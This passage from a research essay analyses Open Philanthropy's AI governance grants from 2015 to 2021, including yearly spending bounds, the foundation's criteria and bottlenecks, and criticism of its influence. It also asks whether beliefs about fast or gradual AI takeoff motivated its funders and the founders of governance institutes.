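Muehlhauser's labels are short, so the matches for three of the 2020 grants (the research scholars, the doctoral places and the planning grant) are inferences. The three missing amounts were probably small. If each was as large as the Wilson Center's June grant, they would add about $0.5 million to the 2016 total and $1 million to the 2020 total.

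Two other figures are uncertain. In 2018, Open Philanthropy promised FHI up to £13.4 million (roughly $18 million) over three years, but it lists the award at $12.25 million. Using the larger figure would raise the upper bound for 2018 by about $2 million. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* lists $2,893,125 for a grant that Open Philanthropy puts at $3,457,284. Using the smaller figure would lower the upper bound for 2020 by $0.2 million.

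### Yearly totals

The lower bound for governance spending includes none of the money from Muehlhauser's "under 35%" grants, 35% from the middle class and 90% from the "over 90%" grants, which are the smallest shares his classes allow. The upper bound includes the largest shares, which are 35%, 90% and 100% respectively.

For 2017, the grants in the top class total $2.10 million, and counting 90% to 100% of that gives $1.89 million to $2.10 million. OpenAI's $30 million grant adds $10.5 million to $27 million. The FHI and Future of Life Institute grants, which also total $2.10 million, add between nothing and $0.73 million. The 2017 total is therefore $12.39 million to $29.83 million.

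The same method gives the following totals, in millions of dollars (rounding causes small discrepancies):

| Year | Grants under 35% | Grants 35–90% | Grants over 90% | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 1.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2016 | 0.10 | 0.23 | Missing | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 2017 | 2.10 | 30.00 | 2.10 | 12.39 | 29.83 |
| 2018 | 13.01 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 5.87 |
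| 2019 | 4.80 | 0 | 55.00 | 49.50 | 56.68 |
| 2020 | 5.98 | 0 | 3.03 | 2.73 | 5.12 |
| Total | 27.17 | 30.33 | 61.35 | 65.83 | 98.16 |

Muehlhauser's list ends in 2020, so the grants of 2021 have no such classification. Nearly all the known money went to CSET, which received $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August. The others were much smaller:

| Recipient and purpose | Amount | Source of amount |
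| --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI, research and training (2021 or early 2022) | $2,537,600 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for International Security and Cooperation, AI and strategic stability | $365,361 | Longterm Wiki |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, AI safety standards | $300,000 | Good Ventures |
| Wilson Center, a pilot AI policy training programme | $291,214 | Longterm Wiki |
| Université de Montréal, a research project on AI | $210,552 | Good Ventures |
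| Center for a New American Security, risks from militarized AI | $101,187 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University, AI Index | $78,000 | Good Ventures |

Open Philanthropy spent roughly $43 million to $51 million on AI governance in 2021, with more than nine-tenths going to CSET. The upper bound counts every grant in full. The lower bound leaves out the GovAI grant, because its date is doubtful, and the Montréal grant, because its project may not have been about governance, and counts 90% of the rest.

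### The total without CSET and OpenAI

Removing the two largest grants changes the picture for 2015 to 2020 completely:

| Grants counted | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | $65.8 million | $98.2 million |
| All except CSET | $16.3 million | $43.2 million |
| All except OpenAI | $55.3 million | $71.2 million |
| All except both | $5.8 million | $16.2 million |

Together the two grants make up at least 79% of the governance money and perhaps as much as 93%. The only other 2019 grant on the list went to 80,000 Hours, so the foundation may have awarded almost nothing for AI governance that year apart from the CSET grant.

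The OpenAI grant's place in a history of governance research is also debatable. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes the grant as $10 million a year for three years and the start of a partnership. According to Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support*, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee the company's work on safety and governance. At the time, OpenAI mostly did technical research. A board seat is a way of governing AI, since directors can influence what a company builds, but it doesn't produce many governance researchers.

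Most of the growth in dollars went to one think tank, and the number of recipients grew later. Of the 22 grants that Muehlhauser put in his top class, Open Philanthropy made one in 2016, three in 2017, three in 2018, one in 2019 and fourteen in 2020. At least seven of the fourteen were for less than $120,000 each, and together those seven totaled less than $400,000. Several of the fourteen paid think tanks or consultants only to explore possible projects on AI accidents and competition between countries. GovAI and CSET already existed by the time Open Philanthropy was funding this many recipients.

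Award dates also make the changes look more sudden than they were for the recipients, who spent the money over several years. If the OpenAI grant is spread evenly over three years and the CSET grant over five, the annual range is $5–12 million for 2017, $5–15 million for 2018, $13–22 million for 2019 and $13–16 million for 2020. This looks more like steady growth, though CSET still accounts for most of the money in 2020.

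Muehlhauser wrote that spending on AI governance varied greatly from year to year, depending on staff time and especially on which opportunities the foundation happened to find. This fits the figures well. The $55 million in 2019 reflects Matheny's availability to start a think tank, and the drop in 2020 doesn't imply that anyone at the foundation had become less worried about AI.

### How it chose

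Muehlhauser explained the basic criteria in an interview for Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. The foundation asks how important, neglected, and tractable a problem is, where tractable means that more money could make a difference. He thought AI risk was important and neglected, but he was much less sure that it was tractable. The foundation also considered whether a problem suited philanthropy in particular. Companies had a profit motive to advance AI, and governments had little reason to plan for consequences many elections away.

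Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that might not be tractable because it practices what it calls hits-based giving. Like a venture capitalist, it expects many grants to fail and hopes a few will succeed well enough to make up for them. Inside Philanthropy reported that by March 2019 Open Philanthropy had given more than $110 million to work on AI risk of all kinds, half of it to CSET, compared with more than $327 million for global health and development.

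Muehlhauser opened his 2020 post with an example of highly successful philanthropy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the fate of its more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president arranged. Later that year, the senators introduced a law that paid to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser added that he was not comparing AI to loose nuclear weapons. He picked the example for its success, so it shows that a policy grant can have an enormous effect but is little evidence of how often that happens.

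The senators knew that they wanted fewer unguarded warheads, but a funder of AI governance first has to choose what Muehlhauser calls an intermediate goal, something achievable in the near term that would make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely. One candidate is stricter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Another is faster AI progress, which might make politics less bitter by making everyone richer but would leave less time to solve the technical and political problems.

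Muehlhauser calls this problem sign uncertainty. The foundation doesn't know whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, so the expected value of pursuing it could be positive or negative. He gives an example with two possible grants of $1 million each:

| | Grant that can only fail or help | Grant that can also do harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of no effect | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of losing 100 units of benefit | 0% | 20% |
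| Chance of gaining 100 units of benefit | 40% | 40% |
| Expected benefit | 0.4 × 100 = 40 units | 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units |
| Cost per unit of benefit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Both grants have a 40% chance of success, but the riskier one also has a 20% chance of doing harm. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, the riskier grant has half the expected value of the safer one, even though it is twice as likely to help as to harm. Cutting the safer grant's chance of success from 40% to 20% would reduce its expected value by the same amount. If the riskier grant's chance of harm rose to 40%, its expected value would be zero.

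This matters because Open Philanthropy only makes grants above a threshold of expected benefit per dollar. Hits-based giving can succeed even when many grants achieve nothing, but it has much less room for grants that do harm. Muehlhauser encountered sign uncertainty (doubt about whether a project would do good or harm) more often in AI governance than in technical alignment work, so governance projects were harder to justify.

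In 2020 he had no concrete list of intermediate goals, because his views on their likely effects were still changing. The foundation therefore favoured work that could be useful whichever goals turned out to be right:

- **Research on what to aim for.** GovAI was Muehlhauser's main example. The foundation also gave UCLA's law school $1.5 million to hire two fellows for three years, as Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* explains.
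- **The few goals it already trusted.** One was to develop better methods for gaining assurance that advanced AI systems are safe, and to make officials aware of how hard this is. The grants to WestExec, RAND and Lohn were for this purpose.
- **Field-building.** This means spending on people, careers, networks and institutions rather than on particular findings. Scholarships and career advice are examples.
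- **Training and advice for people in power.** CSET belongs here, as do the Wilson Center's seminars for congressional staff and officials.

The last of these is by far the largest in dollars because it includes CSET. Advisers can help officials pursue whatever policy turns out to be best, but they also form opinions of their own, so funding them is not entirely neutral. The foundation paid for CSET's research before anyone there had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, so it could hardly have judged in advance whether that policy would do good or harm. In 2020 Muehlhauser listed an early semiconductor study by Khan among work that had probably improved the odds of a good outcome. He thought each item had probably helped only slightly, and that there was typically still some uncertainty about whether it had helped or done harm.

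Muehlhauser investigated most of Open Philanthropy's small grants to think tanks and consultants, but the Committee for Effective Altruism Support investigated the 2020 grants to GovAI and for Oxford's research scholars and doctoral students. Organisations in the effective altruism movement therefore had a different route to funding from those outside it.

### Three bottlenecks

Open Philanthropy had more money for AI governance than it could find good uses for. In 2021 Muehlhauser, giving his personal view, wrote that it had struggled since about 2015 to find grants that met its threshold. He attributed this to three bottlenecks.

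One was a lack of people. Muehlhauser estimated that there were a few thousand committed longtermists in the world. By one estimate there were about 6,500 active effective altruists, and 40% of respondents to a 2019 survey chose the long-term future as their top cause, which suggests about 2,600 longtermists. Only a small fraction of them had the interest and experience to work on AI governance. Flynn had complained of a similar shortage at FHI in 2017, and it evidently persisted after four years of funding.

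Another was a lack of what he called strategic clarity. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with experienced people in the field, and found very little agreement on which would do more good than harm. They did not even agree whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. He suspected there was less consensus than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had been in the field long enough to form a view.

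The foundation needed research to find clear goals. If it had already had them, it could have hired almost anyone competent to pursue them. The remaining bottleneck was that such research is hard to delegate to people who don't share the funder's perspective. Occasionally this was because a project could reveal dangerous information. More often, it was because a researcher who isn't thinking about the very long run will end up answering a slightly different question. For example, a trade economist asked about export controls might study their effect on prices and jobs, when the funder wants to know whether the controls make a disastrous war more likely.

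One reader disagreed that people had already tried hard to find good goals. He had seen little of the basic work he would expect from a serious attempt, such as lists of plausible goals, scenario planning or tabletop exercises, and he thought this work would be reasonably tractable. Muehlhauser had said only that several people, including himself, had researched what goals to pursue without gaining much clarity. If the reader was right, the field had neglected methods that governments and armies use routinely, and it could have avoided some of its confusion.

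The bottlenecks are strong evidence that a lack of money did not hold the field back after Open Philanthropy arrived. More money was available than good projects could use. But a rich funder looking for projects to support may have encouraged people to enter the field or to propose larger projects than they otherwise would have.

### Grantees who did not share the funder's outlook

Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking had supported work by people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism, some of whom may never have heard of it. He explained that there were very few longtermists.

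If he meant dollars, this can only be true if he counted CSET's staff as outsiders, since CSET received more than half the total even under the least favourable assumptions. Calling them outsiders seems fair for the former intelligence officers and judges who worked there, but less so for Matheny, who had studied existential risk at FHI. If he meant the number of grants, CSET matters much less, and the list supports him fairly well, since it includes several Washington think tanks, a civil liberties group and two consulting firms.

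Muehlhauser stated this policy openly in 2020, writing that much of the work the foundation funded would concern immediate and tractable issues, provided that it had a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI. Grantees did not have to care about transformative AI themselves. For example, a think tank worried about the next decade could accept money to study accidents with military AI, even if the foundation funded the study out of concern for the next several centuries.

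This weakens any explanation of the field's growth that relies on beliefs shared by everyone in it. The funder's beliefs affected most recipients only by determining who got money.

### The criticism that one donor had too much influence

In 2019 Inside Philanthropy called Open Philanthropy potentially the largest funder of AI oversight. Its reporter had mixed feelings about effective altruism, often finding it too prescriptive and top-down, but praised the foundation for analysing its own choices in public.

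The criticism became much harsher after ChatGPT. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The critics it quoted feared these fellows would draw lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also worried that the resulting rules could favour leading AI companies with ties to the foundation.

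*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that the AI safety community, which Open Philanthropy supported, sustains itself by recruiting people and producing knowledge at the same time, through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members then take jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations. Open Philanthropy's grants fit part of this description. From 2018 to 2020 it gave nearly $8.8 million to the careers service 80,000 Hours. It also supported the Wilson Center's seminars partly to "identify and empower influential experts", according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)*.

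The foundation's defenders can reply that it didn't require its grantees to agree with it and published its reasons for most of its large grants. It also had no detailed programme to impose, since Muehlhauser could not say which policies would do more good than harm. Buchanan, a former CSET researcher who worked in the White House, has denied answering to anyone outside it. The foundation chose AI risk partly because almost nobody else was funding work on it, so without its money officials might have had far fewer independent experts to consult.

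These replies are fairly convincing against the charge that the foundation dictated policy, but less so against the milder charge that it set the agenda. A donor can influence a debate by choosing which questions to fund, even if every researcher reaches an honest conclusion. At least four of the 2020 grants went to projects on AI accidents or assurance, and the recipients might well have studied something else if a different donor had approached them.

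Concentrated funding is a problem even if the foundation chose its grants well. When researchers and their likely next employers all depend on one funder, the researchers have a reason not to question its priorities. Grant records can't show how often researchers held back for this reason, because they don't include projects that people decided not to propose.

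## What did the founders and the funder believe about the speed and date of advanced AI?

Grant records show what Open Philanthropy paid for, but its reasons appear only in what its staff wrote and said. The record used here starts in 2015, before Dafoe's group existed, and consists of posts by those staff and talks and papers by Dafoe and Bostrom. As reasons for working on advanced AI, they often said that it might come soon and that the stakes were enormous, and fairly often that progress might be sudden. None of them gave gradual takeoff as a reason for starting or funding an institute.

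### Open Philanthropy's first report

Open Philanthropy's brief 2015 investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, helped the foundation decide whether to look further into the subject. The foundation thought that machines might become able to do most or all human cognitive work this century, and that progress could be "surprisingly rapid, leaving society underprepared for the transition". It also summarised Bostrom's argument that AI could go very quickly from human-level to much greater intelligence, and considered such scenarios plausible enough to prepare for.

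But the foundation called the speed of progress from subhuman to superhuman AI "highly uncertain" and did not commit itself to a fast takeoff. It gave the example of chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. It also thought that a narrow system, such as one that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might change the world before anyone built a general one, so that the risks would look very different by then. A similar idea was central to Christiano's essay three years later. The foundation took it as a reason to be unsure about Bostrom's scenario, not as a reason to fund governance.

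Dates mattered more in deciding whether to act at all. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so people who could see the danger more clearly might later do the important work and make early efforts redundant. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made a similar point about slow takeoff. The foundation answered that many researchers in a recent survey gave a 10% chance that machines would match typical humans at most professions within ten years, and that a new field of research could need years to mature.

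It also described a political danger that does not depend on the speed of takeoff. If one country expected another to gain a large military advantage from AI, that expectation alone could upset nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and an adviser to the foundation, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks. The foundation had the impression that MIRI and FHI had not made such scenarios a major focus. By 2015, the foundation had therefore noticed a gap in governance research, although it thought advocating regulation would be premature.

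### Karnofsky's reasons in 2016

Karnofsky based his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years only partly on surveys. In the one he considered most useful, Müller and Bostrom asked leading researchers when machines would be able to do most human professions. The researchers' median date for a 10% chance was 2024 and their mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that most of these answers were off the cuff, and that people who think about such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology. He put more weight on long discussions with Amodei and two other young researchers, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, in which they tried to list the main remaining technical problems. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would find a chance of at least 1%, but only fairly confident that it would find at least 10%.

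In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post that shares its main title with the earlier report, Karnofsky argued that a 10% chance was enough to act on because the stakes were so much higher than in the foundation's work on US policy. The estimate also weakened an objection that had once impressed him, that present-day technical research would be useless because AI would change so much before it became transformative. He considered 20 years urgent by the standards of philanthropy, since a new field can take that long to produce results.

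He said misuse and accidents would be more dangerous if AI improved "relatively rapidly and unexpectedly", because society would have less chance to prepare. He thought this might happen if a few conceptual breakthroughs turned out to have very general uses, but he did not predict it.

The other place is his discussion of job losses. He tentatively gave them lower priority than misuse and accidents, partly because he expected them to develop gradually and leave opportunities to respond. He also thought they were less extreme and less neglected. The takeoff explanation instead predicts that gradual change should make a social problem more attractive to a governance funder. Job automation is not the same as takeoff, but the reasoning would carry over, because a foundation that looks for neglected problems will tend to leave the slow and visible ones to others.

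Some of Karnofsky's plans assumed that there would be warning before transformative AI arrived. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to imagine various scenarios, work out how governments and companies should react to each, and identify signs that one was becoming more likely. Such work would be of little use if AI went from unimpressive to superintelligent within days. He also expected that many people would be intensely aware of the benefits and risks by the time transformative AI was very close. But he didn't present this as a theory of takeoff, and he preferred to support work that would be useful in many scenarios because nobody could be certain when transformative AI would come or what form it would take.

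Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, by Holden Karnofsky, is the most useful statement of motive from these years. Karnofsky (2016) summarised it in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on 6 September.

He first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and found them interesting, but hardly any computer scientists endorsed them, which he took as a sign that the experts had good counterarguments. By 2012 he thought the main counterargument was that MIRI assumed advanced AI would act as an agent with its own goals, when people could instead build it as a tool that only gives answers. Then he moved to San Francisco, met people who worked on machine learning, and gradually realised that most of their colleagues had not thought about the question.

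Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had the largest effect. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead, the prominent computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. The critics' arguments seemed weak, and none of the critics used the argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. During 2015 he also changed his mind significantly about how soon to expect transformative AI, which made the cause even more attractive.

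He does not mention the speed of takeoff anywhere in this account of AI risk. He comes closest when he complains that MIRI's staff had thought they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, an idea he had found unrealistic. His listed reasons for changing his mind include timelines but not takeoff, which is fairly strong evidence against the takeoff explanation of Open Philanthropy's entry into the field. It is weaker evidence about governance, since his account is mostly about alignment.

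### The grant to a critic of fast takeoff

The best evidence that gradualist ideas influenced the funder is a grant to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had argued against fast takeoff for years. He discussed the subject with Karnofsky and a colleague in April 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), the foundation saw "some possibility" that a few more advances as important as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI. It thought a few insights were more likely to produce a system that quickly learned to improve itself in many areas than one that was immediately good at everything.

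Hanson thought a sudden takeoff by a single AI was very unlikely, mainly because he expected intelligence to have many separate parts. If 50 parts contributed equally to a system's performance, doubling the contribution of one would raise the total by only 2%. Large software systems, ecosystems and economies also tend to improve through many small changes.

Hanson also argued that an AI could gain total dominance only if it needed nothing from anybody. A group that invents something usually gains an advantage, but for most of history others have been able to copy the invention or sell the inventor something it lacks. Europeans did not leave the rest of the world behind completely in the Industrial Revolution, partly because they still needed to trade with it. Hanson thought the economy might grow enormously faster in the near future, but not because of one superintelligent machine.

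Two months later the foundation made the grant, which came to $277,435 with a later addition for teaching costs. According to Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016), Hanson would spend three years analysing a future in which AI develops through the steady accumulation of pieces of software and no single group controls it. In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson planned to describe the economics of software in detail, assume that those economics wouldn't fundamentally change, and work out what happens as software slowly takes over the economy. He invited people who expected future AI to be different to say how, in terms a software engineer or economist would understand.

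This was the largest of the 2016 grants that Muehlhauser later counted as AI governance. Including it, the foundation spent between $0.33 million and $0.52 million on governance that year. So the foundation was paying for work on a gradual scenario two and a half years before it funded CSET.

The foundation had not come to believe in that scenario, however. It wrote that this was not "necessarily the most likely way" for AI to develop, and its main worry was that it might later decide it could have foreseen that the scenario was very unlikely. It valued Hanson as an original thinker who already had an outline, and it hoped others would apply his method to other scenarios. The grant was about a two-hundredth of what the foundation later gave CSET.

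### Policy for an intelligence explosion

Early governance research at Oxford assumed that the transition to advanced AI could be rapid. In their paper on public policy, Bostrom and colleagues asked what governments should do if superintelligence were coming this century. They assumed, without trying to prove it, that early versions might quickly build better ones, "plausibly leading to an 'intelligence explosion'".

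Much of their advice depends on the speed of the transition. Countries typically need years or decades to design good institutions and agree on them, so during a rapid transition they might rush through bad rules or let good ones become outdated. Bostrom and colleagues therefore wanted governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and adopt global arrangements much faster than they negotiate treaties. They also thought somebody would need the power to intervene where rivals' failure to cooperate would otherwise lead to catastrophe, perhaps through intensive surveillance or strict control of dangerous knowledge.

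They also listed rapid AI progress among their aims, partly because people alive now might otherwise miss the benefits, which could include far longer lives.

These passages come from the 2018 version of a paper first written in 2016, so they may have been written after Dafoe decided to work on AI. Even so, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn were working on policy while assuming an intelligence explosion. That would be surprising if the takeoff explanation were right.

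Surveys that Bostrom and colleagues cite suggest that AI researchers generally expected a slower takeoff. Respondents put the probability that superintelligence would follow human-level machine intelligence within 30 years at 75%. A 30-year gap would be a slow takeoff even by Bostrom's categories, though "within 30 years" also includes much shorter gaps. The respondents built AI systems for a living and most had not studied takeoff, so their answers are weak evidence of what governance researchers believed.

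### Strategic risks and the shortage of time

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had a programme officer for AI risk, Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FHI. In his talk to effective altruists, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) distinguished misalignment from "strategic risks", which come from how powerful governments and companies respond to the prospect of transformative AI. They might race to develop it, start a war before a rival gets it, or use it for the benefit of a few. A race also makes accidents more likely, as in FHI's race model. Dewey thought effective altruists had paid too little attention to strategic risks.

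Dewey compared two possible worlds to explain the foundation's strategy. In one, transformative AI comes "somewhat by surprise", perhaps relatively early, and few people have spent their careers thinking about it. In the other, lively professional fields have existed for some time, with experts who criticise each other's work. Dewey thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second world, and the foundation planned to build those fields.

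His word "surprise" could mean an early date or a sudden jump. But the test he said the foundation applied to its work concerned dates: whether the work would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. The foundation increasingly thought it could make the biggest difference if timelines were short, though it did not necessarily consider short timelines the most likely case. Dewey still put the chance at over 10% by 2036. He had kept the end date fixed so that the forecast would not slide forward every year.

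He also admitted that the foundation was "not really sure how to build this field". It could fund machine learning professors and their students to work on technical safety, but no academic department trained people who understood AI, geopolitics and the history of technology together. So the foundation was making scattered, experimental grants. If a new belief about takeoff had shown it what governance work to fund, Dewey would probably have mentioned it.

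Dafoe began a talk at another effective altruism event in the same year by arguing that researchers who want to reduce deaths from war should study the rare, enormous wars that cause most of them. He then extended the argument to human extinction. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived about a century, there would be about 10,000 trillion future lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a great deal. Dafoe (2017) presented the numbers as a way of thinking and not as a serious estimate.

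Dafoe expected "big things" from machine intelligence between the early 2020s and 2080, and thought a 10–20% chance of human-level AI within the next decade or two was more than enough to justify a large research effort. He saw an allegory in the defeats of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who had been confident of beating AlphaGo easily. He did not want humanity to be equally surprised, and hoped for at least a few years' notice to adapt politics and international institutions.

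His argument for focusing on races was about how much time developers would have for testing. He described a conjecture that alignment might not be especially hard if developers had enough time to test the finished system, much as drug companies test a medicine before selling it. Without that time, testing would be almost impossible. The important question would then be whether developers have the incentives and the time to test, and in a race they would lack both.

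The time in this conjecture is how long a developer can wait between finishing a system and using it, which depends on how close its rivals are. It differs from both the date AI arrives and the length of takeoff. Even if AI arrived in 2080 after decades of steady progress, two companies a week apart could still skip the tests. The conjecture also reverses the takeoff explanation, in which time makes governance possible. Dafoe wanted governance because it could give engineers time to test.

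### Dafoe on sudden progress

In his interview with Wiblin and Harris the following year, Dafoe explained why AI might advance faster than people expected, using the Atari game Frostbite as one example. Programs could barely play it from 2013 until the middle of 2015, and a simple extrapolation would have put human-level play between 2050 and 2100. But by the end of 2015, researchers had published systems that played it better than people.

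He also described several forms of "overhang", a stock of something useful that a breakthrough could suddenly release. The world might already have enough computers to run millions of copies of an AGI when somebody finds the right algorithm. Human researchers might have missed simple improvements that an AI researcher would spot. The first machine able to understand the internet and the world's books could draw on a huge amount of knowledge. Training a system also takes far more computing power than running it, and Dafoe estimated that the computers used to train the first AGI might afterwards run 10 million copies of it.

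These are all reasons to think that fast progress is possible, but Dafoe also made a case for AI governance that didn't depend on it. When Wiblin asked what he would say to people who doubted that superintelligence was coming soon, Dafoe replied that they could forget about superintelligence. Even if AI research stopped that day and people only collected more data and built more sensors and computers, he said, the results could still include mass unemployment, a few dominant companies, much more effective repression, and nuclear submarines that can no longer hide.

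Dafoe's 2018 research agenda covered both rapid and gradual change. In its opening scenario, a laboratory thinks it can reach superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months, which would leave little time for legislation. Dafoe called this scenario "urgent, though not implausible" but did not offer it as a forecast. A few pages later he wrote that transformative changes might instead come gradually over decades, "facilitating our anticipation and governance of their arrival". This is the clearest link between gradual change and governance in the founders' early writing, though in the next sentence he allowed that the changes might come suddenly.

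The agenda's first set of questions, "Rapid and Broad Progress?", explains how a sudden advance could happen. One way is by removing a bottleneck, which Dafoe illustrates with a formula in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs. If computing power and data are at 10 and ideas are at 1, progress is 1, and more computers would not help. An insight that raises ideas to 10 would then raise progress from 1 to 10. Before the insight, an observer who tracked only computing power and data would have badly misjudged how close the jump was.

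Dafoe listed Yudkowsky (MIRI's co-founder), Bostrom and MIRI on the side of rapid general progress. He listed Hanson, Christiano, AI Impacts and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel as sceptics of that view, or at least of the version in which one project pulls ahead of the world. He added that most mainstream opinion implicitly agreed with the sceptics, because technology usually advances gradually and unevenly. He did not choose a side, but he called it plausible that AGI would have transformative effects, such as setting off rapid general progress.

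### The published case for gradual takeoff

Christiano's essay and a similar analysis by Grace at AI Impacts appeared on consecutive days in February 2018. Dafoe, GovAI's founder, cited both in the agenda six months later.

Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI best known for his early work on nanotechnology, published a related argument in 2019. He expected advanced AI to emerge as a growing collection of services, some of which would help people build better services, rather than as one agent that rewrites itself. His view resembles the "ecology" perspective in Dafoe's 2020 essay. Drexler's argument may have influenced how GovAI thought about the subject, but the publication came too late to have influenced GovAI's founding.

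Their ideas had circulated before publication, and the founders and the funder had heard both sides. Bostrom and colleagues thanked Christiano, Drexler and Hanson for comments and discussion, so leading gradualists were talking to the Oxford group by 2018. They also thanked Katja Grace, who had argued against Bostrom's case in 2014. Yet their paper still assumes that an intelligence explosion is plausible. The acknowledgements in Dafoe's agenda are similarly mixed. They include Grace and Cotton-Barratt, but also Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, as well as Karnofsky and Muehlhauser from Open Philanthropy.

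### Muehlhauser's "crunch time"

By 2021 Muehlhauser had written of an "AI crunch time", the period when people would make the decisions that most affect the outcome of transformative AI. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He thought many of the most important decisions would be made by officials in the United States, China and a few other countries, by AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps by a few semiconductor firms.

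This is nearer to the gradualist case for governance than anything Karnofsky wrote in 2016. A period of 2 to 15 years gives officials time to act, and Muehlhauser advised people to spend the years beforehand building the credibility and experience they would need. But crunch time is not the same as takeoff, because it could be a ten-year contest between governments that ends in a sudden leap. Muehlhauser also noted that many of the important decisions might come before crunch time. He gave the numbers as personal guesses, without arguing for them, and published them more than two years after the CSET grant, so they aren't evidence of what the foundation believed when it made that grant.

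He reported that experienced people in the field disagreed about the most likely routes from AI to catastrophe and about whether anyone could align a superhuman system built with roughly existing methods. They could still have agreed about takeoff speed. But if the field had been created by people coming to share a belief in gradual takeoff, it would be odd for its members to be so divided about what they were trying to prevent.

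Muehlhauser also named the research since 2015 that had most helped him think about AI governance. He chose recent work on timelines and economic growth, CSET's studies of semiconductors, and Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated human brains, but he did not include Christiano's essay.

### Before and after the founding decisions

The table records which reasons each text appeals to. "Possible" means that the authors discussed the idea without adopting it.

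| Date | Text | Timelines | Stakes | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy, first report | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| April and June 2016 | Open Philanthropy, Hanson meeting and grant | No | Briefly | Possible | Possible, and worth a study |
| 2016 | Karnofsky, on the philanthropic opportunity | Yes, at least 10% in 20 years | Yes | Possible, and would increase the risks | Only for job losses, as a reason for lower priority |
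| September 2016 | Karnofsky, on changing his mind | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2016–2018 | Bostrom and colleagues | Assumed, this century | Yes | Yes, as an assumption | No |
| 2017 | Dewey | Yes, over 10% by 2036 | Yes | Unclear ("surprise") | No |
| 2017 | Dafoe, talk | Yes | Yes | No, but little time for tests | No |
| May 2018 | Wiblin and Harris, interview with Dafoe | Yes | Yes | Possible, with several mechanisms | No, but present AI is already risky |
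| August 2018 | Dafoe, research agenda | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible, and easier to govern |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy, CSET grant | No date given | Yes | No | No |
| 2021 | Muehlhauser | Yes, probably 2025–2060 | Yes | No | Partly, with 2 to 15 years for decisions |

Dafoe's group is older than Christiano's essay, but Open Philanthropy made the CSET grant eleven months after the essay was published. By then, Karnofsky had also been hearing Hanson's arguments for nearly three years. The foundation could have changed its mind about takeoff in that time and acted on it, but its explanation of the grant gives no sign that it did.

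Worry about rival developers is compatible with either a fast or a gradual takeoff. In Bostrom's book, the central danger is a single machine that nobody can control, while Dewey and Dafoe talked about rival companies and governments, as one would expect in a gradual takeoff with many developers. This difference gives the takeoff explanation some support, since it suggests that the foundation's whole picture of AI had changed. But FHI's race model also had many developers, and it assumed that one of them would win everything. The foundation had also already raised the danger to nuclear deterrence in 2015.

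### Public statements as evidence of motive

Karnofsky thought that exaggerated press coverage of AI risk had already made premature regulation more likely, and he didn't want to add to it. This could explain some of Open Philanthropy's silence about fast takeoff, in which machines become superintelligent in days, even if its staff privately thought this quite likely. But it doesn't explain silence about gradual takeoff well, because gradual takeoff sounds less alarming and would have made the foundation's interest in policy easier to justify.

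Dewey and Dafoe had less need for caution because they were speaking to effective altruists who mostly knew the arguments. They still talked mainly about when advanced AI might arrive, what was at stake, and races to develop it.

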